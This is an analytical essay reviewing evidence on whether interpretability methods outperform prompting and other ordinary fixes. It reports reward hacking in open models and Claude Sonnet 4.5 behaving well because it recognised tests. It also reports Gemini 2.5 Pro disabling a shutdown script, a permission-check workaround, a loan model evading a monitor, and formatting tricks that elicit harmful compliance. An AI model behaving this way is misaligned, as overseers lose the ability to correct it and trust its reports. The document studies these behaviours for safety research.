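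Many claims about a model's beliefs also imply a prediction about how it would act if it believed something else. One system card stated that a model had considered its workaround for a permission check legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have stopped if it had thought the workaround was illegitimate. The team advises testing such predictions by changing the prompt or the activations where possible, and otherwise treating causal claims from tool output as "suggestive evidence". For the permission check, Anthropic could rerun the task with a clear statement that the workaround is forbidden. If the model still used it, the claim about its belief would offer little reassurance.

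Quoted excerpts deserve particular caution. CHIVE found supporting clues in the NLA texts for 30% of the false claims, so an author can often find a sentence to illustrate a claim even if it is false. A system card could report how many texts the investigators read and how often similar sentences appear when the claim is known to be false.

Adding the missing comparison would take little extra work. In a small version of the two-team test suggested for case studies, two people or two copies of an agent could judge the same transcript, one with the tool and one without. If both were 90% sure that the model knew it was breaking a rule, the tool would have added little beyond corroboration. If only the one with the tool thought so, the investigators would know which claim most needed an experiment. They could also include questions with known answers to find out whether the tool tends to make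 judgements more accurate.

Anthropic has kept using these methods since the CHIVE result. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, includes white-box analyses in its section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. If those analyses mostly repeat what the transcripts show, they provide much less independent support for the assessment than readers might assume.

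## Do fixes guided by interpretability beat ordinary fixes?

An explanation can help a developer change a model even if it is too vague to predict the model's behaviour, as most of the readings in the CHIVE tests were. For example, a score for how strongly each training example contributes to a fault explains very little, but a developer can use it to delete the worst examples.

Instead of using interpretability, a developer could try a cheap alternative, such as asking a language model to screen the data, writing a better prompt, or fine-tuning the model on better examples. For each kind of fix guided by interpretability, we need to know how well the best alternative worked and how much both cost. Who ran the test also matters, because much of the evidence on data and training comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools.

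### Deleting the data behind a fault

Goodfire did its most detailed work on open data from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 publishes the preferred and rejected responses it trained Olmo 3 on, along with intermediate checkpoints and training recipes, so Goodfire could change one component, retrain, and compare the result with the official model.

Bhalla and colleagues developed a method to predict what preference data will teach a model before anyone trains on it. They run the existing model over both responses in each pair and record which SAE features are active. They group features that tend to appear together, and group pairs whose responses cover similar topics. For each pair, they measure how much more a group of features appears in the preferred response than in the rejected one. To score a feature group on a topic, they average this difference over the pairs on that topic and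 subtract its average over all the other pairs.

The subtraction removes differences found across the whole dataset, such as preferred responses being longer. A large positive score suggests that the model will learn to show more of those features when writing about that topic.

To check the predictions, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Ai2's Dolci dataset and compared its replies before and after. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version of the method, which looks for effects limited to one kind of prompt, accounted for 58%.

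Those figures are high, but they aren't compared with predictions made by ordinary methods. If annotators prefer answers with more headings, the trained model will probably write more headings, and simply counting headings in the data would predict that. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* argues that a language model reading the data would have to guess what the trained model will learn, whereas Goodfire can measure it. That may be true, and it would be easy to test by scoring a language model's guesses on the same data.

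The most serious fault Goodfire traced was that training on Dolci weakened resistance to jailbreaks. Ordinary testing can find this too. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* ran the same evaluation on Olmo 3 7B after each stage of training and also found that preference training made it less safe. Goodfire went further by tracing part of the fault to particular preference pairs, often ones in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request framed as fiction and the rejected response refused.

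The method looks more valuable for faults that nobody would think to test for. For example, it found a cluster of fan-fiction prompts in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred responses contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals, so training made the model more likely to write such stories.

Goodfire could not always fix the faults it found this way. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress four behaviours that appeared only with certain prompts: the fan fiction, flattery of people with nonsensical physics theories, recognition of benchmark questions, and invented links to sensitive resources. Their best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant, and it was partial. For the fan fiction, they used an ordinary method, deleting examples with a text-pattern search. The model still learned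 some of the behaviour, perhaps because an earlier stage of training contained a much larger set of similar stories.

#### A comparison with prices

Goodfire has also published a rare head-to-head test that includes costs, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026). The paper examines a fault in OLMo 2 7B that nobody planted. After preference training, the model complied with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. For example, it would refuse to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but would usually write one if the user added "no more than 50 words".

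Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that the model refused before preference training but complied with afterwards. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activations on the refusal from those on the harmful reply, then averaged these differences across prompts to get one direction. They also computed the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected responses in all 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences aligned with that direction.

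For comparison, they also ranked the pairs in two other ways, by GPT-5-mini's toxicity score for each response and by a gradient-based estimate of each pair's influence on the fault. They then deleted the top-ranked pairs, repeated the preference training and measured the harmful response rate on 120 prompts from real users.

| Way of ranking the pairs | Cost of ranking | Needs the 150 example prompts |
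|---|---|---|
| Activation direction | $30 | Yes |
| Gradient method | $320 | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | $500 | No |

Deleting the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by activations cut harmful responses by 63%, more than deleting the same number ranked by either rival method. Both rivals did better when the fewest pairs were deleted. Deletion didn't noticeably reduce scores in mathematics or instruction following, though it made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the same 30,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores.

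The result is more convincing because GPT-5-mini also scored the final models, which if anything should have favoured its own ranking. But the judge's instructions mentioned only toxicity, while the other two methods had 150 examples of the exact fault. Xiao and Aranguri made the comparison fairer by also trying instructions with a few worked examples of harmful requests that came with formatting limits, and the judge did no better. A small text classifier trained on the 150 examples would also take little compute and be worth testing.

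The $30 also leaves out the cost of building the direction. To find 150 suitable prompts, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000. They generated 100 replies to each prompt with and without the formatting instruction, from each of two versions of the model, and had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million replies. Ranking the data with GPT-5-mini required scoring only 756,000 responses. At the same price per response, the search for prompts would have cost about $2,100, which would make GPT-5-mini ranking the cheapest method for this fault. But ten replies to each prompt might have been enough, which would reduce the total cost of the activation method to about $240 and make it cheaper than GPT-5-mini ranking again.

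Xiao and Aranguri's third fix needs less precision. Twenty language models had written the responses in the training data, and removing every pair that involved the four worst models cut harmful responses by 84%. If all 20 models contributed equally, this would delete about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for removing the top 30,000 pairs. A developer might get much of the same benefit by reading a sample of each model's responses and dropping the models whose responses looked bad.

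The work covers one fault in one fairly small model. The researchers diagnosed the fault before using the tool, having first noticed it because the prompts had an odd format. They also grouped pairs and test prompts automatically and found a general rise in harmful compliance, but they don't claim that this would have led them to the specific fault.

#### Data cleaning without the activations

*No Second Run* (2026), a paper about using AI agents in pre-training, describes how agents can trace faults without looking inside the model. The agents looked for repetitive patterns in a model's answers to greetings and common questions, then searched for the data that could have caused them. They traced suspicious data back through six pipelines and checked the intermediate files from more than 30 processing stages. People decided which leads to pursue and approved each fix. In one case, files of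 repetitive configuration text, some of it sensitive, had been included in the training data by mistake, and the model was repeating the text in its replies.

Goodfire's method has to beat this sort of unaided practice, which agents are making easier. Agents can also find the processing step that let the bad data in, which a ranking of training examples doesn't reveal. However, text copied from a configuration file is easy to search for, while a subtle preference spread over thousands of pairs would be harder to find.

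Agia and colleagues (2025), cited by Orgad and colleagues, used influence functions to find demonstrations that made a robot worse at its task. After removing such demonstrations, they achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. Robots learn from human demonstrations that vary a lot in quality, so it's plausible that most of the data was useless or harmful. If so, simpler rules, such as keeping the fastest successful demonstrations, might also do well. The 33% figure doesn't measure the uplift, which is how much better a robot performs when trained on the third of the data chosen by influence functions than on the third chosen by the best simple rule.

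### Changing what training rewards

Instead of deleting examples, a developer can keep them and change what the model gains from them. The $r - \lambda s$ correction, which subtracts a tool's score for an unwanted trait from the reward, is the most direct way. It works because of a standard result about this kind of training. If a model starts with probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and training penalises it for straying too far from where it started, the ideal trained model is

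$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty. Suppose two answers were equally likely at first and differ only in that one has emojis. Annotators' taste for emojis adds 1 to its reward, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Without a correction, training makes the emoji answer $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other. If the tool scores the emojis at 1, setting $\lambda = 1$ cancels the advantage, and the answers stay equally likely. Setting $\lambda = 2$ makes the emoji answer about seven times *less* likely, so the developer can push against a trait harder than the data pushes for it. Deleting examples can't do that.

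The sum relies on $s$ measuring only emojis. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by targeting bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables one at a time. Correcting for one habit usually reduced the others too. This happened most with linear probes, which seemed to detect heavy formatting in general. SAE features were more precise but had a weaker effect. The ordinary fix is very simple here. The researchers measured the habits by searching for the relevant characters, and a developer could calculate $s$ from the same search without any interpretability tool.

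The correction did well on refusals, which are harder to detect with a text search. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. It also kept much of the general improvement from preference training. Bhalla and colleagues don't compare it with the obvious alternative of adding several thousand well-chosen refusals to the data.

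The correction worked less well on sycophancy. Increasing $\lambda$ reduced sycophancy to roughly its level before preference training but no lower, and large values damaged the model's general abilities. The data contained few clear examples of sycophancy, so the correction had little to act on.

#### Persona vectors and their black-box twin

A persona vector is the direction in a model's activations that separates replies showing a trait, such as flattery, from replies that don't. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Developers can use the vector to screen training data by measuring how far each example points in the trait's direction, an idea Xiao and Aranguri extended to other behaviours. Developers can also limit drift during fine-tuning by adding the vector to the model's activations, then removing it when training ends. During training, the vector supplies the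 flattery in the examples, so the weights don't have to change to produce it.

Inoculation prompting does the same thing without changing the activations. The developer adds a line such as "flatter the user" to the prompts during training and removes it afterwards. Because the instruction can account for the flattery in the training data, training puts less pressure on the model to flatter users in general.

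Bhalla and colleagues compared interpretability-guided fixes with ordinary ones on traits they had planted in a model. They rewrote 5% of the training data to make the model cheerful, formal, overconfident, averse to conflict or obsessed with goblins. The traits then appeared in about half of the model's replies on one set of test prompts. Inoculation prompting, steering during training and the reward correction all reduced the traits substantially, and none was clearly best throughout. For faults like these, a developer could use inoculation prompting, which takes one written sentence, instead of a steering vector.

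For refusals, inoculation prompting produced no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it. When they steered towards refusal on the preferred responses, the trained model became less sensitive to the refusal vector, which may have counteracted the intervention. Steering on the rejected responses instead worked better, but not as well as the reward correction.

This result matters for any plan to use interpretability features as rewards. A direction that tracks refusal in the current model may stop tracking it once training optimises for that direction, and the developer could then be rewarding a number that no longer measures refusal. Developers can guard against this by testing the model's behaviour separately after every round of training.

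### Steering a finished model

The largest independent comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tested a dozen or so methods of steering a model after training. It used 500 concepts and the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The goal was to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the original request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

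The researchers also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a passage. For detection, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (learns small edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (trains a small add-on to the weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' new method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
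| Difference in average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting was the simplest method, and it won easily. A language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the request. Prompting beat the SAE on about 95% of concepts. The gap was wider on the larger version of Gemma 2, where the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07 while the SAE stayed at about 0.16. Larger models follow instructions better, and today's leading models are far more capable than either version.

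The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at adding them. A direction that reliably indicates a concept may not be one the model uses to produce it, so a developer can't assume that a tool that detects a concept accurately will also be good at fixing the model's behavior.

The SAE's low score was partly due to bad labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled SAE features by matching them to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With labels from several of the forums, the SAE steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. Prompting also improved with the new labels and stayed ahead of the SAE.

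Their test was easier in one respect, because they kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels from each forum. A developer has to fix a given fault even if no feature matches it well. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research than in production.

AxBench tests a task that suits prompting. Steering's best-known success came in a case where developers needed to change a model's behaviour without instructing it in the prompt. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model was recognising the tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot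 To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better there than more complex interpretability methods.

A prompt assuring the model that the situation is real could easily make it more suspicious, so a more realistic test is the stronger alternative to steering. Building one takes longer than subtracting a vector, and it might not fool the model, but it would avoid the risk that the vector itself altered the behaviour under study. Steering repaired the evaluation without changing the model, so Anthropic still had to fix the 8% by other means.

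### Catching faults as they happen

Developers who can detect a fault during training can stop the run or repair the task that encourages it. Many researchers once expected SAEs to be good at detecting such faults. They reasoned that a detector built from a few meaningful features should not rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so should keep working when conditions change.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether detectors built from SAE features generalise better than ordinary linear probes. They trained both to recognise users with harmful intentions, then tried them on different datasets and on jailbreaks absent from the training data. The linear probe scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the new material. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data properly. Around 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe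 on the new material, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team cut back its basic research on SAEs as a result.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it separated them because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected the data before comparing methods, so the linear probe also benefited.

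Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched that benefit without SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they found accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well with simple methods, and adding SAEs to a set of ordinary detectors gave no consistent gain. They had wanted SAEs to win, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they recall being "initially tricked by promising results", which vanished whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline. A later experiment suggests one reason for the failures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, despite accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

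Linear probes are also white-box tools, so these results favour a simpler kind of interpretability over SAEs. Testing whether probes beat ordinary practice requires comparing them with a language model that reads the text. In AxBench, the linear probe scored 0.940 and the language model 0.929, so the probe had little advantage in accuracy, at least for concepts visible in the text.

Probes have a much clearer advantage in compute. A probe uses activations the model has already calculated, so it adds only a little arithmetic for each token, while a monitoring model has to process all the text again.

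That saving matters most for long agent runs, and Goodfire has built probes to catch reward hacking in them. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the benchmark, for three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max). The researchers used simple made-up coding examples to find a direction for reward hacking. One of the texts that activated it most strongly was about computers built to do well on speed tests, which suggests the direction represents something broader than cheating at code.

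Goodfire states that its probes catch cases that language models miss when monitoring a model's written reasoning, and that monitoring with language models is "slow and prohibitively expensive". The first point doesn't show that probes are better, because the language model may catch just as many cases that the probes miss. For example, if a probe and a language model each catch 480 of 600 cases of reward hacking, and the probe catches 90 that the language model misses, then the language model also catches 90 that the probe misses. Together they catch 570. In that situation, a company should run the probe on everything and use the language model only on a sample, or on runs where the probe's result is uncertain.

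Accuracy figures for such a probe also depend on how common the behaviour is. On a benchmark where 96% of runs contain reward hacking, a monitor that always raised an alarm would be right 96% of the time. Goodfire also defines reward hacking broadly, including reasoning about hidden tests and reproducing a solution from memory. A convincing comparison would use runs that people had labelled without seeing either monitor's output, and would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate.

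Goodfire suggests using the probe's alarms to pause training runs and to find impossible or broken tasks, which developers can then repair. This is safer than subtracting the probe's score from the reward, because the model gets no direct benefit from evading the probe. Anthropic's use of monitors in production shows only that a company can afford to run white-box tools on real traffic.

### Did the insight come before the design?

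Architectural changes could have much larger effects than any of these repairs, but it's harder to tell what interpretability contributed to them. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that architectural improvements still come largely from trial and error.

Attention sinks illustrate the difficulty. In a transformer, each attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among earlier tokens. When none of those tokens is useful, the head often puts most of its attention on the first one, whatever it is. Researchers discovered this by studying attention patterns in trained models. Gated attention, which lets the model turn down a head's output, gives the head another way to contribute nothing and greatly reduces the sinks.

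When a team led by Alibaba's Qwen researchers tested gated attention in 2025, it compared many ways of adding gates and found which improved performance. The effect on attention sinks helped explain why the best version worked. Earlier research on sinks may well have influenced what the team tried, but the comparison could have found the same design without that diagnosis.

Fine-tuning offers a clearer case. Orgad and colleagues credit interpretability findings with inspiring representation fine-tuning, which learns small edits to a model's activations instead of changing its weights. LoReFT, a method of this kind, scored 0.741 on AxBench, compared with 0.615 for LoRA, the usual low-compute method, after training on the same examples. Here the interpretability findings did come before the method, and the method beat an ordinary one. However, the benchmark's lead author also helped invent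 LoReFT. Developers who use LoReFT also don't inspect anything inside the model, so its success is a credit to interpretability research but is little evidence of how much interpretability tools help.

A company could get better evidence by recording where each proposed design came from before testing it. If 20% of the proposals based on interpretability improved the model and only 5% of the others did, the company would have a reason to use interpretability when choosing what to try next.

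### How strong is the evidence for each kind of fix?

| Intervention | Rival tested | Costs compared? | Result | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a finished model | Prompting, fine-tuning | No, but prompting was simplest | Prompting clearly better | Academics |
| Detection with SAEs | Linear probes and other simple detectors | No | SAEs worse or no better | Google DeepMind, academics |
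| Detection with linear probes | Language model reading the text | No | Nearly equal on 500 concepts | Academics |
| Reward-hacking probes | Language model reading the reasoning | Goodfire says probes are cheaper | Probes catch some extra cases | Seller |
| Deleting data ranked by activations | Language-model judge, gradient method | Yes, except the cost of finding examples | Better with many deletions, worse with few | Seller |
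| Correcting the reward | Inoculation prompting | No | Similar on planted traits, better on refusals | Seller |
| New designs | LoRA | Same training examples | LoReFT better | Its inventors |

The best-supported finding is that prompting works better than interpretability-based methods when a developer wants to change how a finished model talks or behaves and can simply ask it to. AxBench tested this on 500 concepts, and prompting stayed ahead even in a rebuttal written to defend SAEs. The evidence against using SAEs as detectors is nearly as strong, because separate teams reached the same conclusion, including some that had hoped for the opposite.

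The best evidence among the positive results is for deleting data ranked by activations. Xiao and Aranguri started with a fault that arose naturally, retrained the model after each fix, included a random control and published most of their costs. But the study covers only one fault, and the company that ran it has a product to sell. An outside team could settle whether the advantage is real by repeating the comparison on 30 faults and giving the language-model judge the same examples. This would cost a few thousand dollars per fault, plus retraining.

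The reward correction was tested on more models, but against weaker alternatives. Probes are probably a good choice for monitoring because they need so little compute, even if they turn out to be no more accurate than a language model. The evidence on architecture is the weakest, because nobody can check whether the same team would have found the same design without looking inside the model.

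## Is beating a baseline the right test for interpretability?

AxBench ranked SAE steering well below prompting, and Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research after plain probes did better. Both judged SAEs by whether they outperformed simpler methods at tasks people already wanted done. Some researchers think this is the wrong test for interpretability tools, or at least shouldn't be the only one.

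### The case for the test

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability itself. They rate such work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action has a useful effect. A tested method for correcting a fact stored in a model's weights rates high on both, while a paper that merely suggests its findings "could inform safety research" rates low.

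They also want researchers to show that their methods surpass prompting and fine-tuning. They call comparing interpretability methods only with each other "grading on a curve". This is a separate requirement because a method can have a proven effect without being the best one available. Orgad and colleagues rate Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 highly on both scales, and subtracting the direction that represents being tested did change the model's behaviour. There is less evidence that no other method would have worked as well. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team writes that it can't think of an alternative it would expect to outperform steering there, but this is weak evidence because the comparison is only imagined.

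The complaint about weak comparisons dates back to at least 2023, when, as Orgad and colleagues note, Stephen Casper, who led the trojan experiments described earlier, argued that poor evaluation was holding back practical tools. If researchers judge an explanation by whether it looks right, they treat a guess as a finding. If they choose which examples to show, they reward methods for their best results, but a developer needs to know how a tool usually performs.

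Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view through its work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving them, and judged progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations from a small number of features. The error fell, but the team couldn't say what that was useful for. It learned far more from comparing SAEs with plain probes.

In December 2025, the team announced that it was no longer trying to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. It now starts with a "North Star" goal, such as catching a model that is secretly working against its developers. It then picks a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards that goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

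For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so the team didn't go on to use white-box tools.

### Benefits that arrive late

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered the DeepMind team with a story about Venetian glass. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, which were very useful. A Dutch spectacle-maker combined lenses into a spyglass in 1608, and Galileo soon improved the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate distant ships through it, and the senators doubled his salary. Pointing it at the sky had no practical use, but when he did, he saw the moons of Jupiter.

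The story shows that undirected research can succeed, but not how often. It is a single success picked from an unknown number of attempts, like the case studies of NLAs. Galileo was also driven by more than idle curiosity. A reader pointed out that he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his day, and Bau agreed and edited the essay. The DeepMind team allows this kind of exploration, provided researchers stop after about two weeks to ask whether they have found anything. Galileo's telescope had also already passed a baseline test, because the senators could see ships through it hours before they could with the naked eye.

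Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives examples from AI, including the way transformers keep track of word order. Researchers studied the weaknesses of the original method and what models had learned from it, then designed replacements that helped make today's very long prompts possible. They might never have started this work if they had needed to beat a baseline within a month.

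However, Potts counts informal analysis as interpretability, even when it relies on intuition and trial and error. By that definition, interpretability has clearly been useful, but that is little evidence about whether SAEs or NLAs will be. He also finds no comparable success in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, OpenAI found and fixed the problem through the model's behaviour, its later training and its system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used mechanistic analysis. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of adversarial testers for now, but would also invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests stop working.

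Potts applies one standard to methods he would use and another to methods he would fund, and I think he is right to. Suppose a funder supports ten methods, each with a one-in-ten chance of eventually becoming very valuable. This is a sensible bet if one success would repay the cost of all ten, and none of the methods needs to beat prompting today. But if all ten teams announce that their methods help developers build better models, about nine will be wrong. Anyone who claims a practical benefit now should support the claim by comparing the method with unaided practice.

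Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They mainly criticise methods presented as useful to someone, rather than research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding.

Many papers don't qualify for that exemption. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. It classified 76% as demonstrating or discussing a concrete practical impact, but only 11% as including a user study. These figures don't show that most of the claims are unsupported, because a paper can prove its usefulness without a user study, and merely discussing an impact was enough to be counted in the 76%.

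*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examines unsupported claims more directly, using four language models to compare what interpretability papers claimed with what their methods could establish. For instance, a paper might claim that a feature causes a behaviour after showing only that the two occur together. Depending on which model judged them, 34% to 51% of the claims went further than the evidence. The models agreed with each other only moderately, so the true share is uncertain.

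A funder still needs some way to tell that a long-term bet is failing, because without a deadline no one can show that the promised benefit has failed to arrive. Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, offers a partial answer in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wants to understand neural networks fully, which he admits might be impossible. He would measure progress by whether researchers can remove everything outside a proposed circuit without changing the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain.

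In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison favours the new method because the team trained special models that were easier to interpret. Gao also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, so his programme could still disappoint.

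Measures like these are suitable for deciding whether to continue a project, but they can track technical progress without measuring usefulness. The DeepMind team's reconstruction scores, for example, improved for months without showing whether SAEs were useful. A funder should ask why a better score on the researchers' own measure would eventually help somebody.

Bau and the DeepMind team disagree largely about how many researchers should follow their curiosity. The team agrees that some should, but thinks too many already do. It admits that this is hard to judge, and neither side offers figures.

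### Can a metric improve while nobody learns anything?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a critical essay on the DeepMind team's approach, describes two scoreboards, one for whether researchers have learned something real about a model and one for whether a chosen metric has improved. The essay warns that the second may replace the first. It argues that researchers who study activations must compete with people who simply write prompts, which takes less work, so the research that survives will be whatever wins on the metric.

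A method can change a model's output without explaining how the model works. A prompt can get a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, but it reveals nothing about how the model represents bridges. Still, interpretability methods take extra work, which matters to a developer who has to choose a method this week. It's fair to count that work, but not to assume that a new method will always require as much.

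The essay's main example is the NLA, which it describes as failing on both scoreboards. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the text, and the text may describe thoughts the model never had. These are good criticisms, but they don't fit very well with the theory that only methods that win on a metric survive. If that were true, the NLA should have disappeared.

Researchers can also test understanding without asking whether a model improved. The DeepMind team wants new methods compared with baselines, and insights tested with predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The timing of the test may matter too. According to the team, Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic usually explores a puzzle freely, is wary of focusing on objective tasks too early, and finds them most helpful as a final check. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful.

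Two models can get the same benchmark score even though one reasons soundly and the other relies on a shortcut that will fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using interpretability to evaluate models and tell these two apart. For this to work, interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

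The paper's main example is a translation model that must choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish and picks the masculine "el doctor". Suppose one neuron controls this choice, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or to men, which wouldn't. Both explanations fit the training data, but they make different predictions about a sentence that mentions a female doctor or a man with another job, so a researcher can test which one is right.

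The researchers themselves judge that interpretability isn't ready for this role. They rated four families of methods by judgement rather than measurement, and none clearly meets all three conditions of being reproducible, falsifiable and predictive. They rated probes as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as not reproducible.

This kind of evaluation also needs a baseline. A developer could discover the translation model's bias by running a thousand sentences about doctors, nurses and engineers, without finding the neuron. The neuron is worth finding if it predicts mistakes that a good set of ordinary test sentences would miss. The CHIVE experiments tested something similar, and no tool beat the transcript.

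### When nobody can check the answer

Prompting has an advantage in tests where the model's output shows whether it followed instructions. Gao is more interested in questions that a model's behaviour can't settle, such as whether it is scheming (behaving well only to protect a hidden goal). He compares understanding a network to using a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at each step. Without one, a programmer has to add print statements and guess at the fault from their output.

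The best black-box evidence, a model's written reasoning, may also be getting worse, because it could stop reflecting how the model actually thinks. Anthropic reports that Claude has internal thoughts that don't appear in its output, and concern about unwritten reasoning is part of the case for the company's new research priorities. A monitor that reads the transcript could therefore outperform interpretability tools in every comparison today but become nearly useless in two years.

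That is a good reason to invest in white-box tools, but it doesn't show that they will work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds it unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the dangerous failures that behavioural methods handle badly. White-box tools could also get worse as transcripts become misleading, because people who read NLA texts often use the transcript to tell true statements from invented ones.

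If the argument is right, uplift should grow as the black-box evidence gets weaker. Existing experiments give mixed results. Pando fits the argument, because its best gradient method beat prompting only when models gave false reasons or none. AuditBench doesn't, because stronger concealment training turned the white-box tools' average gain on document-trained models into a loss. But two of its five white-box tools worked by steering the model to be more honest, so training a model not to confess may have weakened them directly. Researchers could run a cleaner test by giving investigators less and less of the written reasoning and measuring uplift at each step.

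Someone who believes a tool is useful only where nobody can check its results can dismiss any failed test as an easy case where prompting is enough. To avoid this, the tool's supporters should name in advance a checkable case that resembles the ones they care about, and agree that failure there would count against the tool. They should also accept evidence from false alarms. If an NLA's readings mention deception just as often when a model has no reason to deceive anyone, they are worthless as evidence of deception. Researchers can show this without finding a model that actually schemes.

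Researchers can often build such a case, because the answer only has to be hidden from the investigator, as in an auditing game. To imitate an AI whose work is too advanced for people to judge, the DeepMind team suggests forbidding investigators from looking at a model's outputs and letting them show those outputs only to a weaker model.

Deception is harder to imitate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector. The dangerous kind of deception is strategic, in which a model tries to create a false belief to get something. A poker player who bluffs does this, but an opossum that plays dead is probably acting on instinct.

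In one example, researchers trained a model to assess loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor didn't detect this. The model may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may just have learned to write harsher summaries for some people. Until somebody finds out which, we can't tell whether a deception detector that doesn't flag the model is right or wrong.

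Other test cases have similar problems. A model prompted to play a dishonest character may only be role-playing when it lies, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so it states the falsehood sincerely. Researchers can train a model to deceive, but they still have to work out what the model believes and wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think that written reasoning is a sound source of labels for current models but may not be for future ones. Those labels also cover deception that a developer could find by reading the reasoning, whereas a white-box detector is most needed when the model doesn't write down its plan to deceive.

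They conclude that none of these workarounds seems sufficient alone. The same problems affect black-box detectors, including asking a model whether it has just lied, so a white-box tool isn't automatically better when nobody knows the answer.

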